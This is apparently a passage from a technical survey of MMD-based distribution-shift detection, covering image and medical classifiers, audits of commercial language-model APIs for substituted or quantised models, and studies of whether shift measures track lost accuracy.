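|---|---|---|
| Noise: weak / medium / strong | 0.10 / 0.23 / 0.87 | 0.07 / 0.30 / 1.00 |
| Geometric: weak / medium / strong | 0.70 / 0.90 / 0.97 | 0.63 / 0.70 / 0.87 |
| Adversarial alterations | 0.83 | 0.40 |
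| Images removed from one class | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Medium geometric change and removed images | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Only one class left, with medium geometric change | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adversarial alterations barely change the pixels but are designed to change the classifier's output, which explains the large gap in that row. Detection rates were also higher when a shift affected more of the images. When it affected 10% of them, the KS tests detected it in 54% of runs and MMD in 44%. When it affected all of them, the rates were 84% and 78%. With 10 images, even the best method detected only 20% of shifts on average.

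The pipeline also detected an unsimulated shift between MNIST's official training and test sets. The researchers traced part of it to the sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set.

### A reproduction in 2026

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated part of the experiment to check software for monitoring an online retailer's data. They ran KS tests on raw pixels and on random projections, and MMD on raw pixels. They did not test classifier outputs, so they did not check the original study's best result.

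The three methods' detection rates differed from the published rates by 0.030 to 0.053 on average across sample sizes. At 1,000 images, MMD's rate differed from the published 0.55 by 0.007. KS tests on random projections had the largest gap at that size, about 0.14 below the published 0.55, and Pullu and colleagues could not fully explain this gap.

They also separated the results for the two datasets, which the original tables pool. With 1,000 images, all three tests detected every combined image and label shift on MNIST, but only about 60% of them on CIFAR-10. When the shift consisted of removing images from one class, MMD detected it in 60% of MNIST runs and 27% of CIFAR-10 runs, while the KS tests detected it in at most 27% and 13%. For adversarial alterations on CIFAR-10, the detection rate was 7% for MMD and zero for the KS tests.

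The figures for removed images come from only 15 runs per dataset, in which MMD detected the shift 9 times on one dataset and 4 times on the other. These rates are compatible with a true power of 32% to 84% and 8% to 55%, respectively. Across both datasets, MMD detected the shift in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 9 of 30 in the original table, which used autoencoder features instead of pixels. Chance could easily produce that difference. MMD's lead over KS tests on pixels also does not carry over to class probabilities, where the original KS tests detected 12 of 30.

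Pullu and colleagues used random Fourier features to remove the limit of 1,000 images. The method draws random frequencies from Λ, the kernel's frequency weights, and compares the two samples' average waves at those frequencies. With 500 features, computing time grows only in proportion to the sample size. Detection rates stayed close to those of exact MMD, and the false alarm rate on unaltered data was consistent with the nominal 5%.

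### How a label shift reaches the inputs

Pullu and colleagues describe removing a class as changing the labels "without directly modifying" the distribution of inputs. In fact the input distribution does change, because it is a mixture of the classes and the mixture has new proportions. Write μ_y for the mean embedding of the images in class y. Under label shift,

μ(Q) − μ(P) = Σ_y (q(y) − p(y)) μ_y,

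and MMD is the length of this vector. MMD on inputs therefore depends on how much the class shares change and on how different the classes look to the kernel. If two classes had the same mean embedding, one could replace the other entirely and MMD would stay at zero.

For the experiment with removed images, the formula simplifies. If a class makes up a share π of the data and someone removes a fraction δ of it, then

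MMD(P, Q) = δπ/(1 − δπ) × MMD(P, P₀),

where P₀ is the distribution of images in that class. With ten equally common classes, the results are as follows.

| Fraction of the class removed | New share of the class | MMD as a multiple of MMD(P, P₀) | Images needed, relative to full removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.111 | 1 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.053 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.010 | 121 |

The last column follows because MMD² has to exceed a noise level that is inversely proportional to the sample size. In the reproduction, MMD's median p-value was below 0.05 from 500 images upward when the whole class was missing. For the two smaller removals it stayed above 0.25 at every size up to 1,000, consistent with the table. A better kernel could not have helped much with the smallest removal. With 1,000 images per sample, even a test that used the true labels to compare the share of that class would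 detect a fall from 10% to 9.1% only about 11% of the time.

### Subgroups of patients

Hospitals face a related problem when they use a classifier mainly on one part of the broad population on which it was validated. Each new image would look ordinary among the validation images, so searching for outliers would find nothing, and only comparing whole samples can reveal the change.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated such shifts with 130,486 retinal images from patients screened for diabetic eye disease. They drew the source sample from all patients and the target sample from one subgroup, then compared a deep-kernel MMD test, a classifier trained to separate the samples, and KS tests on the disease classifier's outputs. The table compares the first two after training on 1,000 images, with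 every image reduced to 96 × 96 pixels.

| Target sample | Classifier test, 100 / 500 test images | Deep-kernel MMD, 100 / 500 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 1.00 |
| Lower-quality images | 0.45 / 0.98 | 0.15 / 0.42 |
| One ethnic group | 0.78 / 0.89 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Women only | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.12 / 0.18 |

The classifier test usually did better than MMD, the reverse of the result on CIFAR-10 and its re-collected test set. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, used the same kind of deep network for both tests on retinal images. With 100 test images, the classifier test detected the quality shift 99% of the time, compared with 22% for MMD, so the type of network is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers suspect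 that the community knows more about training classifiers than about training kernels. They also trained the kernel to maximise MMD² rather than the ratio that governs power. They had not found maximising the ratio helpful, although it clearly helped Liu and colleagues on other data.

The power of a learned test depends on the number of training images as well as the number of test images. With 500 test images, the classifier test on full-resolution images detected the shift to women only 4% of the time after training on 1,000 images and 79% after training on 30,000. In the 2023 version, which used the full training set of 78,126 images, it reached 100%. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal image, so a network plausibly needs many examples to learn the difference. Images too poor to diagnose were far easier to detect, and 100 training and 50 test images from each distribution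 were enough.

The KS tests on the disease classifier's outputs need no target images for training, so they suit a hospital with few new scans. They detected the shift to patients with other eye diseases, which plausibly changes the classifier's predictions, but were less reliable on most other shifts.

The size of the subgroup also matters. If a group G makes up a share π of the source population, a shift to that group alone gives an MMD of (1 − π) times the MMD between G and everyone else. Latin American patients made up 69% of the training images and Asian patients 6%, so the factors are 0.31 and 0.94. In the 2024 study, a shift to Latin American patients was the hardest ethnicity shift to detect. The deep-kernel and KS tests missed it, and the classifier test needed 2,000 training images for near-perfect detection.

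Detecting shift in chest X-rays took similar numbers of images. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, ran an MMD test on autoencoder features combined with classifier outputs. When they raised the proportion of male patients, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images per sample. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 only at a 40% increase. They note that a small clinic may need months to take 4,000 X-rays. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) also applies MMD to classifier outputs, using hospital records.

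### Changes that the reduction removes

Any dimensionality reduction maps many different images to the same numbers, so it can hide a shift from the test. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged this but guessed that such shifts would be rare unless someone designed them. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, designed some for two chest X-ray classifiers. Each network's last layer computes its outputs as weighted sums of 1,024 features, and the features can move in many directions without changing those sums. The researchers moved the features in such directions by six different amounts across the two networks. MMD on 64 principal components of the features detected all six changes, and MMD on the outputs detected none. When the researchers then chose a direction outside those 64 components, the test on the components also missed all six.

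The gap also appeared with ordinary image changes such as blur, noise and altered contrast. With 200 images per sample, MMD on the principal components raised an alarm in 97% of cases and MMD on the outputs in 52%. The section on relay data and pathology slides examines whether the extra alarms correspond to lost accuracy. The feature-based test is not always more sensitive. In two further networks, Badea and colleagues changed the features just enough to move the outputs by a set amount. MMD on the outputs detected all four of the larger changes, while MMD on the features detected none.

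## Language-model services that may have changed their model

Many companies sell access to the same published language model, but their customers cannot see which weights produced the text they receive. Providers can cut costs by quantising the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, or by swapping in a cheaper one. They may also fine-tune the model or add a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets them recognise its text later. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses MMD to test whether such services return the same distribution of answers as the published weights. The test works directly on text and needs no neural network to compute features.

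MMD suits this problem well. An auditor with the published weights can draw as many reference answers as computing resources allow. The auditor also chooses the prompts, so only the relation between prompt and answer can change. MMD on a hospital's unlabelled scans cannot detect that kind of change, but here the auditor can compare the answers directly. Each answer is a fresh random draw, so the points are independent, as a permutation test assumes. A customer who paid for a particular model may object to any difference from it, so there is less reason to worry that a significant result reflects a harmless change.

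### Counting matching tokens

Gao, Liang and Guestrin mostly used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia text in one of five languages. They collected ten answers per prompt from the reference model and ten from the altered model, and cut each answer off at 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their kernel is zero for answers to different prompts, so MMD² is proportional to the average, over prompts, of the MMD² between the two models' answers to each prompt.

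For two answers to the same prompt, the kernel counts the positions at which their tokens match. It is called the Hamming kernel, after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings differ. Treat each word as one token and take two answers to "Where is Marseille?":

- It is in southern France
- It lies in southern France

The two answers match at four of five positions, so the kernel value is 4. "It is located in southern France" matches the first answer only at the first two positions, because the extra word "located" shifts every later word by one position.

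The mean embedding under this kernel is a table of how often each token appears at each position, and MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in two such tables. Suppose the reference model gives each of the two listed answers half the time, while the service gives the first one 90% of the time. The tables differ only at the second position, so MMD² = (0.5 − 0.9)² + (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.32.

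The researchers set the threshold by repeatedly drawing two samples from the reference model and recording how large the MMD estimate became by chance. An auditor with few reference answers can instead use the permutation test, which gave similar power.

The Hamming kernel is not characteristic, but it had more power at small sample sizes than two kernels that are. One of them scores 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Ten long answers to a prompt rarely include any duplicates, so nearly all its scores are 0. For Meta's Llama-3 8B, it detected 4-bit quantisation in 5% of runs, against 93% for the Hamming kernel. The other characteristic kernel counts shared substrings of every length. It was also less powerful than the Hamming kernel, and very slow to compute. A kernel based on edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another)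 tolerates shifted words, but it detected the same quantisation only 15% of the time. It takes the form exp(−distance), which is nearly zero for answers dozens of edits apart, so it probably fails in the same way as a Gaussian kernel with too small a bandwidth.

### Which alterations the test detects

The table gives the test's power against three alterations, with ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate. The reference model stores each weight in 32 bits.

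| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.75 |

The median power was 77.4% across the alterations in the main experiment, but it varied widely between models. For Gemma-2 9B, the test hardly distinguished either quantised version from the original. The test was weakest against 16-bit weights, where its power rose only slowly as the researchers collected up to 100 answers per prompt. Other two-sample tests eventually detected this change every time, so 16-bit weights seem to alter the answers in ways that the Hamming kernel mostly misses.

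Fine-tuning was easier to detect. After one pass over 1,000 training examples, the test detected the change to Llama-3 8B more than half the time, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Different models split text into different tokens, so the researchers compared characters when testing one model against another. The test distinguished every pair of models in every run, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where power fell as low as 53%. Comparing characters makes subtle changes harder to detect. Power against 4-bit Llama-3 8B dropped from 93% to 38%, and raising it to 100% took 50 answers per prompt.

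### Differences the kernel overlooks

The Hamming kernel compares only token frequencies at each position, so it ignores how tokens combine. Suppose one model answers "Yes it does" half the time and "No it doesn't" half the time, while another splits its answers equally between "Yes it doesn't" and "No it does". The two models have the same token frequencies at every position, so the MMD between them is exactly zero, although the second model always contradicts itself. The kernel also ignores meaning, so replacing "safe" with "unsafe" changes its value by exactly as much as replacing "safe" with "harmless".

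The MMD test can also be too sensitive to formatting. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared one service's Mistral model with a local copy, and the MMD test reported a difference in every run. The service had dropped the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position. After they restored the space, the test reported a difference in 21% of runs.

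The choice of prompts also limits the test. It detected 8-bit Llama-3 8B in 11% of runs when all the prompts came from English Wikipedia, and in every run when they came from French Wikipedia. If a change affects one of 25 prompts, the average MMD² is a twenty-fifth as large as if it affected them all equally, and the auditor needs about 25 times as many answers. The MMD stays at zero if the change affects only prompts outside the audit, such as a hidden response to a secret trigger phrase, or if it begins after the fiftieth token.

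A provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. MMD² shrinks roughly with the square of the share of requests affected, as it did with the partly removed image classes in the last section, so detecting a 10% substitution takes about 100 times as many answers as detecting a complete one.

### Audits of commercial services

In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin audited 31 services, run by nine companies, that each offered one of four Llama models. They accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as faithful, so a test counted against a service only if it rejected both versions at a 1% false-alarm rate. They repeated the test on ten samples and flagged a service if at least half of the tests counted against it. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

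Eleven of the 31 services differed from the reference: all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Some differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's services passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company.

A flagged service is not necessarily worse than the published model. On 20 programming tasks, the published Llama-3.1 8B solved 67%. The flagged Fireworks version solved 68%, while Groq's solved 26% and Perplexity's 6%. Across pairs of services, the MMD estimate explained about 39% of the variation in the size of their accuracy gap.

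A pass also does not show that a service left its model unchanged, because accepting two reference versions and comparing characters both reduce the test's power to detect changes. Under the same rules, the test never flagged the researchers' own 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B, and flagged the watermarked copy 12% of the time. Some of the 20 services that passed could have made such changes.

The test does not require published weights, since the reference can be another service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used it to compare three resellers of closed models with the official versions. For example, one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers to mathematics and science questions that were statistically different from those of the official versions. According to the paper, a pass applies only to the prompts tested.

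### Cheaper tests

Since 2025, several groups have compared new methods against this MMD test as a baseline. For each prompt, Zhu and colleagues' test takes one answer from the service and 100 from a local copy of the model. It scores each answer by how highly the local model ranks its tokens, then finds where the service's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, these positions are spread evenly.

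Other methods need only the first token of each answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the prompt "x" and compare the probabilities that the service reports for the most likely next tokens. Only 23% of the services they could reach through the OpenRouter marketplace reported these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do without them by searching for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost equally likely. The answer to such a prompt varies between requests even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most likely token. A tiny change in the weights breaks this near-tie, and the service then returns only one of the two tokens.

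Both Chauvin papers report the AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one (0.5 is chance level). The papers use different versions of a benchmark of small changes, so the AUCs are comparable only within a row of the table. Costs are for a year of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

| New method | Measure | MMD test | New method's result |
|---|---|---|---|
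| Rank test | Power against 4-bit Gemma-2 9B with 100 requests, averaged over all substitution shares | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Reported probabilities | AUC and yearly cost | 0.67, $146 | 0.92, $0.14 |
| Tied tokens | AUC and yearly cost | 0.88, $67 | 0.90, $2.20 |

The rank test's advantage is smaller for other models. For 4-bit Llama-3.2 3B the two tests scored 0.64 and 0.63, and neither reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral. The MMD test also had only 100 answers, fewer than half the number in the original set-up. The cost gap between the MMD test and the other two methods is far larger, because the MMD test needs whole answers to many prompts.

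Continuous monitoring is practical at these prices. The 2025 Chauvin study followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. No provider confirmed any of them. The 2026 study followed 53 services for 23 days and detected eight changes. One of these matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one.

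### When some differences are legitimate

Honest providers choose their own sampling temperature, repetition penalties and default system prompts (hidden instructions placed before the customer's text). The MMD test is very sensitive to these choices. Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that it detected a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1 in at least 97% of runs.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore raised the threshold until none of 16 to 18 legitimate configurations set off too many false alarms. With 200 requests, the MMD test then had zero power against a service that answered 10% of requests with another model. Their own method scores how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts one temperature to fit the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain outliers. It detected the substitution 33% of the time for a Qwen model and 89% for a Gemma model.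 The method works because a change of settings shifts all the answers together, whereas partial substitution adds a few outliers, which MMD dilutes by averaging over the batch. However, when the substitute was an earlier Qwen release served by its developer, the method detected at most 7% of substitutions in long answers.

Another approach is to compare models' tool choices instead of their text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a model several equivalent tools, such as three functions for creating a calendar entry, and records which one it calls. Its kernel scores 1 for the same choice in the same situation and 0 otherwise. This is the exact-match kernel that failed on text, but it works here because each situation has few possible outcomes. With 1,000 requests per service, it distinguished all 630 pairs of models, as did the Hamming kernel. When the researchers added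 system prompts without changing the model, the new test raised an alarm in 7% of cases and the Hamming test in 67%. Whether the Hamming test's alarms are errors depends on what the customer was promised, because a hidden system prompt changes the answers but not the weights.

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask about obscure facts that the genuine model answers consistently, even if wrongly, instead of comparing distributions of text. Across 16 commercial services, they detected all 155 substitutions that would plausibly save a provider money or effort, with no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged services. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. They consider the MMD test accurate, but too expensive for frequent use and too sensitive to deployment settings.

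Providers may also cut costs by reducing the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) points out that no existing audit, including the MMD test, offers a way to check this.

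## Relay data and pathology slides: does MMD track lost accuracy?

A hospital mainly wants to know whether its classifier still works on new scans. MMD would show this directly if a small value meant that the classifier was still accurate and a large one that it was not. In 2026, several groups compared MMD with error. MMD tracked error for models of dynamic graphs and of concrete, but not for fault detectors in a power network or for a model that reads pathology slides.

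A harmless shift can have a larger MMD than a harmful one, as a small example shows. Suppose each patient has two measurements. Healthy patients centre on (−2, 0) and sick patients on (2, 0), in equal numbers, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A classifier labels a patient sick if the first measurement is positive. New equipment adds 2 to one of the measurements for everyone. The MMD below uses a bandwidth of 3, close to the median distance between patients.

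| Change | Classifier's error | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 0 |
| First measurement rises by 2 | 25% | 0.33 |
| Second measurement rises by 2 | 2.3% | 0.45 |

Patients vary less in the second measurement, so a rise of 2 there stands out more, but the classifier never uses that measurement. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes measuring the change in each feature separately and weighting it by how much the predictor relies on that feature. In the example, the weights would be 1 and 0, which would rank the two shifts correctly. A sum over single features still misses changes in how the features combine.

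### Fault detectors at eight relays

A protection relay measures current and voltage at one point in a power grid and disconnects equipment when it detects a fault. Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, trained a small neural network for each of eight relays in a simulated 110-kilovolt grid. Each network used 50 milliseconds of local measurements to detect whether there was a fault anywhere in the grid. They set each network's alarm threshold on data from its own relay, then tested the network unchanged at the other seven, giving 56 source–target pairs.

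On average over five training runs, moving a network to another relay raised the false-alarm rate from 0.088 to 0.341 and lowered the share of missed faults from 0.399 to 0.318. The F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error, barely changed (0.730 and 0.734). How much performance suffered depended on where the relays were. The grid has three buses, the junctions where its lines meet.

| Source → target | Pairs | False-alarm rate | Missed faults |
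|---|---|---|---|
| Same bus | 16 | 0.096 | 0.385 |
| Between Bus 1 and Bus 3 | 8 | 0.132 | 0.405 |
| Bus 2 → Bus 1 or 3 | 16 | 0.670 | 0.166 |
| Bus 1 or 3 → Bus 2 | 16 | 0.360 | 0.361 |

The MMD between two relays' raw measurements is the same in both directions, so it could not distinguish the direction with a false-alarm rate of 0.670 from the one with a rate of 0.360. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues instead computed MMD² on the 128 features in each source network's last hidden layer, where the two directions can differ. They took 150 fault windows and 150 normal windows from each relay and compared fault with fault and normal with normal. This made the test easier for MMD than it would be in practice, because a monitor in the field has no labels showing which windows contain faults.

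Over the 56 pairs, the correlation between MMD² for normal windows and the false-alarm rate was −0.38, so larger shifts tended to go with fewer false alarms. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, was −0.19. For fault windows and missed faults, the correlation was 0.35 and the rank correlation was 0.05. The much weaker rank correlations suggest that a few extreme pairs produced most of the linear trend.

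The researchers suggest that a network which flags most normal windows at a new relay may map them to a compact region of its feature space, and that this can shrink MMD even though the error is large. They did not test the idea. Compactness alone raises MMD², because it makes the target windows more similar to one another. MMD² falls only if the compact region is also close to many of the source's normal windows. This is possible because the network's decision depends on a single weighted sum of the 128 features, so a short shift in that one direction can move every window over the threshold while adding little to the overall distance.

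The correlations are weak evidence. They come from one of the five training runs, and the 56 pairs reuse the same eight networks and eight relays. Each source network also had its own bandwidth, so the pooled figures mix eight scales, which could hide a real relation within each network.

### Two hospitals with different scanners

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) gives a clearer case. It studies PathGen-CLIP, a pretrained model that classifies a patch of tissue by comparing the image with phrases for "tumor" and "normal". Three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference, and two others each used a different type.

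Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each outside hospital and measured the distance of each batch's image features from the reference. They divided each distance by the typical distance for batches drawn from the reference. The AUC is for distinguishing tumour patches from normal ones.

| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, as a multiple of the baseline | about 25 | about 25 |
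| Mahalanobis distance, as a multiple of the baseline | about 130 | about 270 |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in average confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

MMD was about the same at both hospitals, but the model lost accuracy at only one. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the spread of the reference data, was twice as large at the hospital where the model did slightly better. Guan and Zhou describe such distances as "unsigned", because they measure any change in appearance, whether or not it moves images towards the decision boundary.

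Even a modest shift could produce the factor of 25, because the baseline is only sampling noise, which is small with 5,000 patches. The 20 batches per hospital come from the same two hospitals, so the study offers two cases rather than forty. That is enough to show that a large MMD need not mean lost accuracy, but not how often this happens.

The last row of the table shows Guan and Zhou's alternative, which measures the model's predictions instead of its inputs. It is the average distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The predictions collapsed towards 0.5 at hospital 4 and moved away from it at hospital 5. The measure needs no labels, but it would fail for a model that becomes confidently wrong.

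Different distances can disagree about which shift is larger. *MASH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from databases of mass shootings, compares its sources in pairs. The three pairs that include the database GVA had the largest gaps in individual variables, with Wasserstein distances of 7.8 to 9.4. Their MMD² was about 0.14, compared with 0.24 for a pair with a Wasserstein distance of 5.0. The benchmark set the kernel's bandwidth with the median heuristic, so if each pair had its own bandwidth, the MMD² values are not on a common scale.

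### Dynamic graphs: a strong correlation over nine datasets

A dynamic graph records who interacted with whom and when, and models learn to predict future links. *Attention Dispersion in Dynamic Graph Transformers* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the MMD between the training period and the later test period of nine such datasets, using features from a trained model called DyGFormer. It compared the MMD with the average precision of DyGFormer and two other models, TIDFormer and TCL. Average precision measures how well a model ranks true links above false ones, and 100 is perfect. The correlations ranged from −0.81 to −0.93, so larger shifts tended to go with worse predictions for all three models.

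| Dataset | MMD | DyGFormer | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.257 | 98.8 | 97.5 |
| Wikipedia edits | 0.271 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Student messages | 0.340 | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| Online course activity | 0.355 | 86.5 | 82.4 |
| Canadian parliament votes | 0.372 | 97.4 | 68.7 |
| Enron emails | 0.457 | 91.3 | 79.7 |
| UN trade | 0.476 | 66.5 | 62.2 |
| US Senate co-sponsorship | 0.697 | 71.1 | 69.6 |
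| UN votes | 0.752 | 55.6 | 51.9 |

The rank correlation for DyGFormer in these figures is −0.90, so the pattern does not depend on one outlier. It depends largely on the last three datasets, though, and the linear correlation among the other six is −0.59. MMD separates the hard datasets from the easy ones better than it orders the easy ones.

The datasets also differ in ways other than the size of the shift. The last three record politics and trade by year or by congress, while most of the others record events by the second. The correlation also uses the raw test score, without comparing it to a score on unshifted data, so a low score may partly reflect a hard task.

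Zhang and colleagues then changed the models while keeping the data the same. They suspected the attention mechanism, which sets how much weight a transformer gives each past interaction and which spread that weight too evenly under shift. They replaced it with differential attention, which subtracts one attention pattern from another to remove what the two share. DyGFormer's average precision rose by 11 points on the Senate data, 24 on UN trade and 26 on UN votes, but changed little on Reddit and Wikipedia. The shift between periods was as large as before, so much of the earlier loss came from a weakness that the three models shared, and MMD predicted error well for models with that weakness.

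### Concrete: one kind of change, one model at a time

Engineers use neural networks to predict how a material deforms at each point inside it, because exact calculations are slow. In *Neural network scaling and generalization for 3D strain fields in heterogeneous materials*, Fourel, Devianne and colleagues (2026) trained four such networks, each on a different type of simulated concrete. The stones in each type made up either 20% or 40% of the volume and were either compact or elongated. They trained a fifth network on all four types.

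The researchers tested every network on all four types and measured MMD between its internal features for the new samples and for its training samples. Within each of the four specialised networks, MMD correlated strongly with mean absolute error, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 for the two trained at 20% stone and 0.88 and 0.86 for the two trained at 40%. The fifth network had low MMD and low error on all four types.

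However, each correlation uses only four points. With so few, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, and only two do. One of the four points is always the network's own training type, where both MMD and error should be low.

A high correlation also doesn't show how much error to expect at a given MMD. The networks trained on concrete with 20% stone had errors of 3.1% to 4.4% on concrete with 40%, compared with about 1% on concrete with 20%. Networks trained at 40% had errors below 1.5% on concrete with 20%. MMD rose substantially in both cases, although accuracy fell much more in the first. Errors were largest where stone meets cement, and concrete with more stone has more of these boundaries, which may explain the difference. The researchers acknowledge that MMD does not fully explain the asymmetry, and they recommend it as a warning that takes little computation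 and shows when a sample lies outside the training data.

### Why the results differ

The concrete study measured the error of a deformation field, which tends to grow gradually as samples move away from the training data. The relay study measured a false-alarm rate, which can jump when many scores cross a threshold together and can rise while missed faults fall. In the relay study, overall accuracy fell only from 0.701 to 0.675, and the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, fell from 0.793 to 0.749. Most of the change was in the balance between false alarms and missed faults, and a distance between distributions cannot show which of the two will increase.

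The studies also varied different things. The concrete study computed each correlation for one fixed network while varying two properties of the material, which is pure covariate shift because the laws of physics stayed the same. In the relay study, the same local waveform may indicate a fault at one location but not at another. The relay study also pooled networks with separate feature spaces, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the graph study presumably trained DyGFormer afresh on each dataset and still found a strong correlation.

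The graph study compared datasets that varied widely in difficulty, whereas the two outside hospitals had nearly equal MMDs but differed in the direction of the shift relative to the decision boundary. The four studies suggest that MMD is most likely to track error when the model stays the same and one kind of harmful change increases. An operator could check this on past shifts that now have labels.

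### D3M: measuring disagreement

Some monitors try to raise an alarm only when a shift is harmful. One approach uses disagreement between models that fit the training data equally well. Such models tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree where the training data don't determine the answer. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor based on this idea, called D3M, which works in three stages.

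1. Train the classifier with a last layer that produces a probability distribution over its outputs instead of a single output.
2. Take a batch of held-out source data and sample many alternative sets of predictions from that layer. Record the largest share of inputs on which any one set disagrees with the classifier's main predictions. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Compute the same quantity for a batch of new, unlabelled data, and raise an alarm if it exceeds nearly all the recorded values.

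The monitor needs no training data once the model is in use, which matters for hospitals that cannot keep copying patient records. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with a deep-kernel MMD test and with Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that must fine-tune models on the training data during monitoring. The table gives detection rates for three shifts known to reduce accuracy, with 50 new samples and a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%.

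| Shift | Deep-kernel MMD | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Pathology slides, another hospital | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The MMD test does no better than chance on CIFAR-10.1 here, but it needed about 1,000 test images from each set to reach its 74% detection rate in the earlier experiment.

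Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records of patients admitted before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to each later half-year. The shift over time barely changed the model's performance, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the methods that look for any shift. When they trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients, performance fell and every method raised an alarm.

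D3M is less stable than competing methods. On the heart data with 50 patients, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 0.33 across runs. Raising its temperature setting makes the sampled predictions more varied, but setting it too high causes alarms even on unchanged data.

### CALD: fourteen shifts, half of them harmless

D3M requires a model trained for the task with a special last layer. Tabular foundation models instead take a labelled table together with new rows and predict the missing labels in one pass, without training on that table. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALD, a monitor for these models.

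CALD briefly fine-tunes the model's final layers to keep its predictions correct on a small labelled set of source data while contradicting its original predictions on the new batch. The loss on the labelled set stays high if the new batch resembles the source data, because the two goals then conflict, and drops if the batch differs from the source data, because the model can then meet both. CALD raises an alarm when this loss is lower than in 95% of trials with unshifted batches.

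The researchers tested it on 14 shifts and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table averages their results separately over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts. A perfect monitor would score 1 in both columns.

| Monitor | Alarm rate on harmful shifts | Silence rate on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Test on predicted class probabilities | 0.88 | 0.47 |
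| Highest predicted probability | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| CALD with the model TabPFN | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| CALD with the model TabICL | 0.95 | 0.57 |

MMD detected nearly all the harmful shifts, but it also flagged five of the seven harmless ones every time, including one where accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. The test on class probabilities flagged shifts less often. In the chest X-ray experiments of Badea and colleagues, MMD on features flagged far more shifts than MMD on outputs. These results suggest that many of those extra alarms probably reflect harmless changes.

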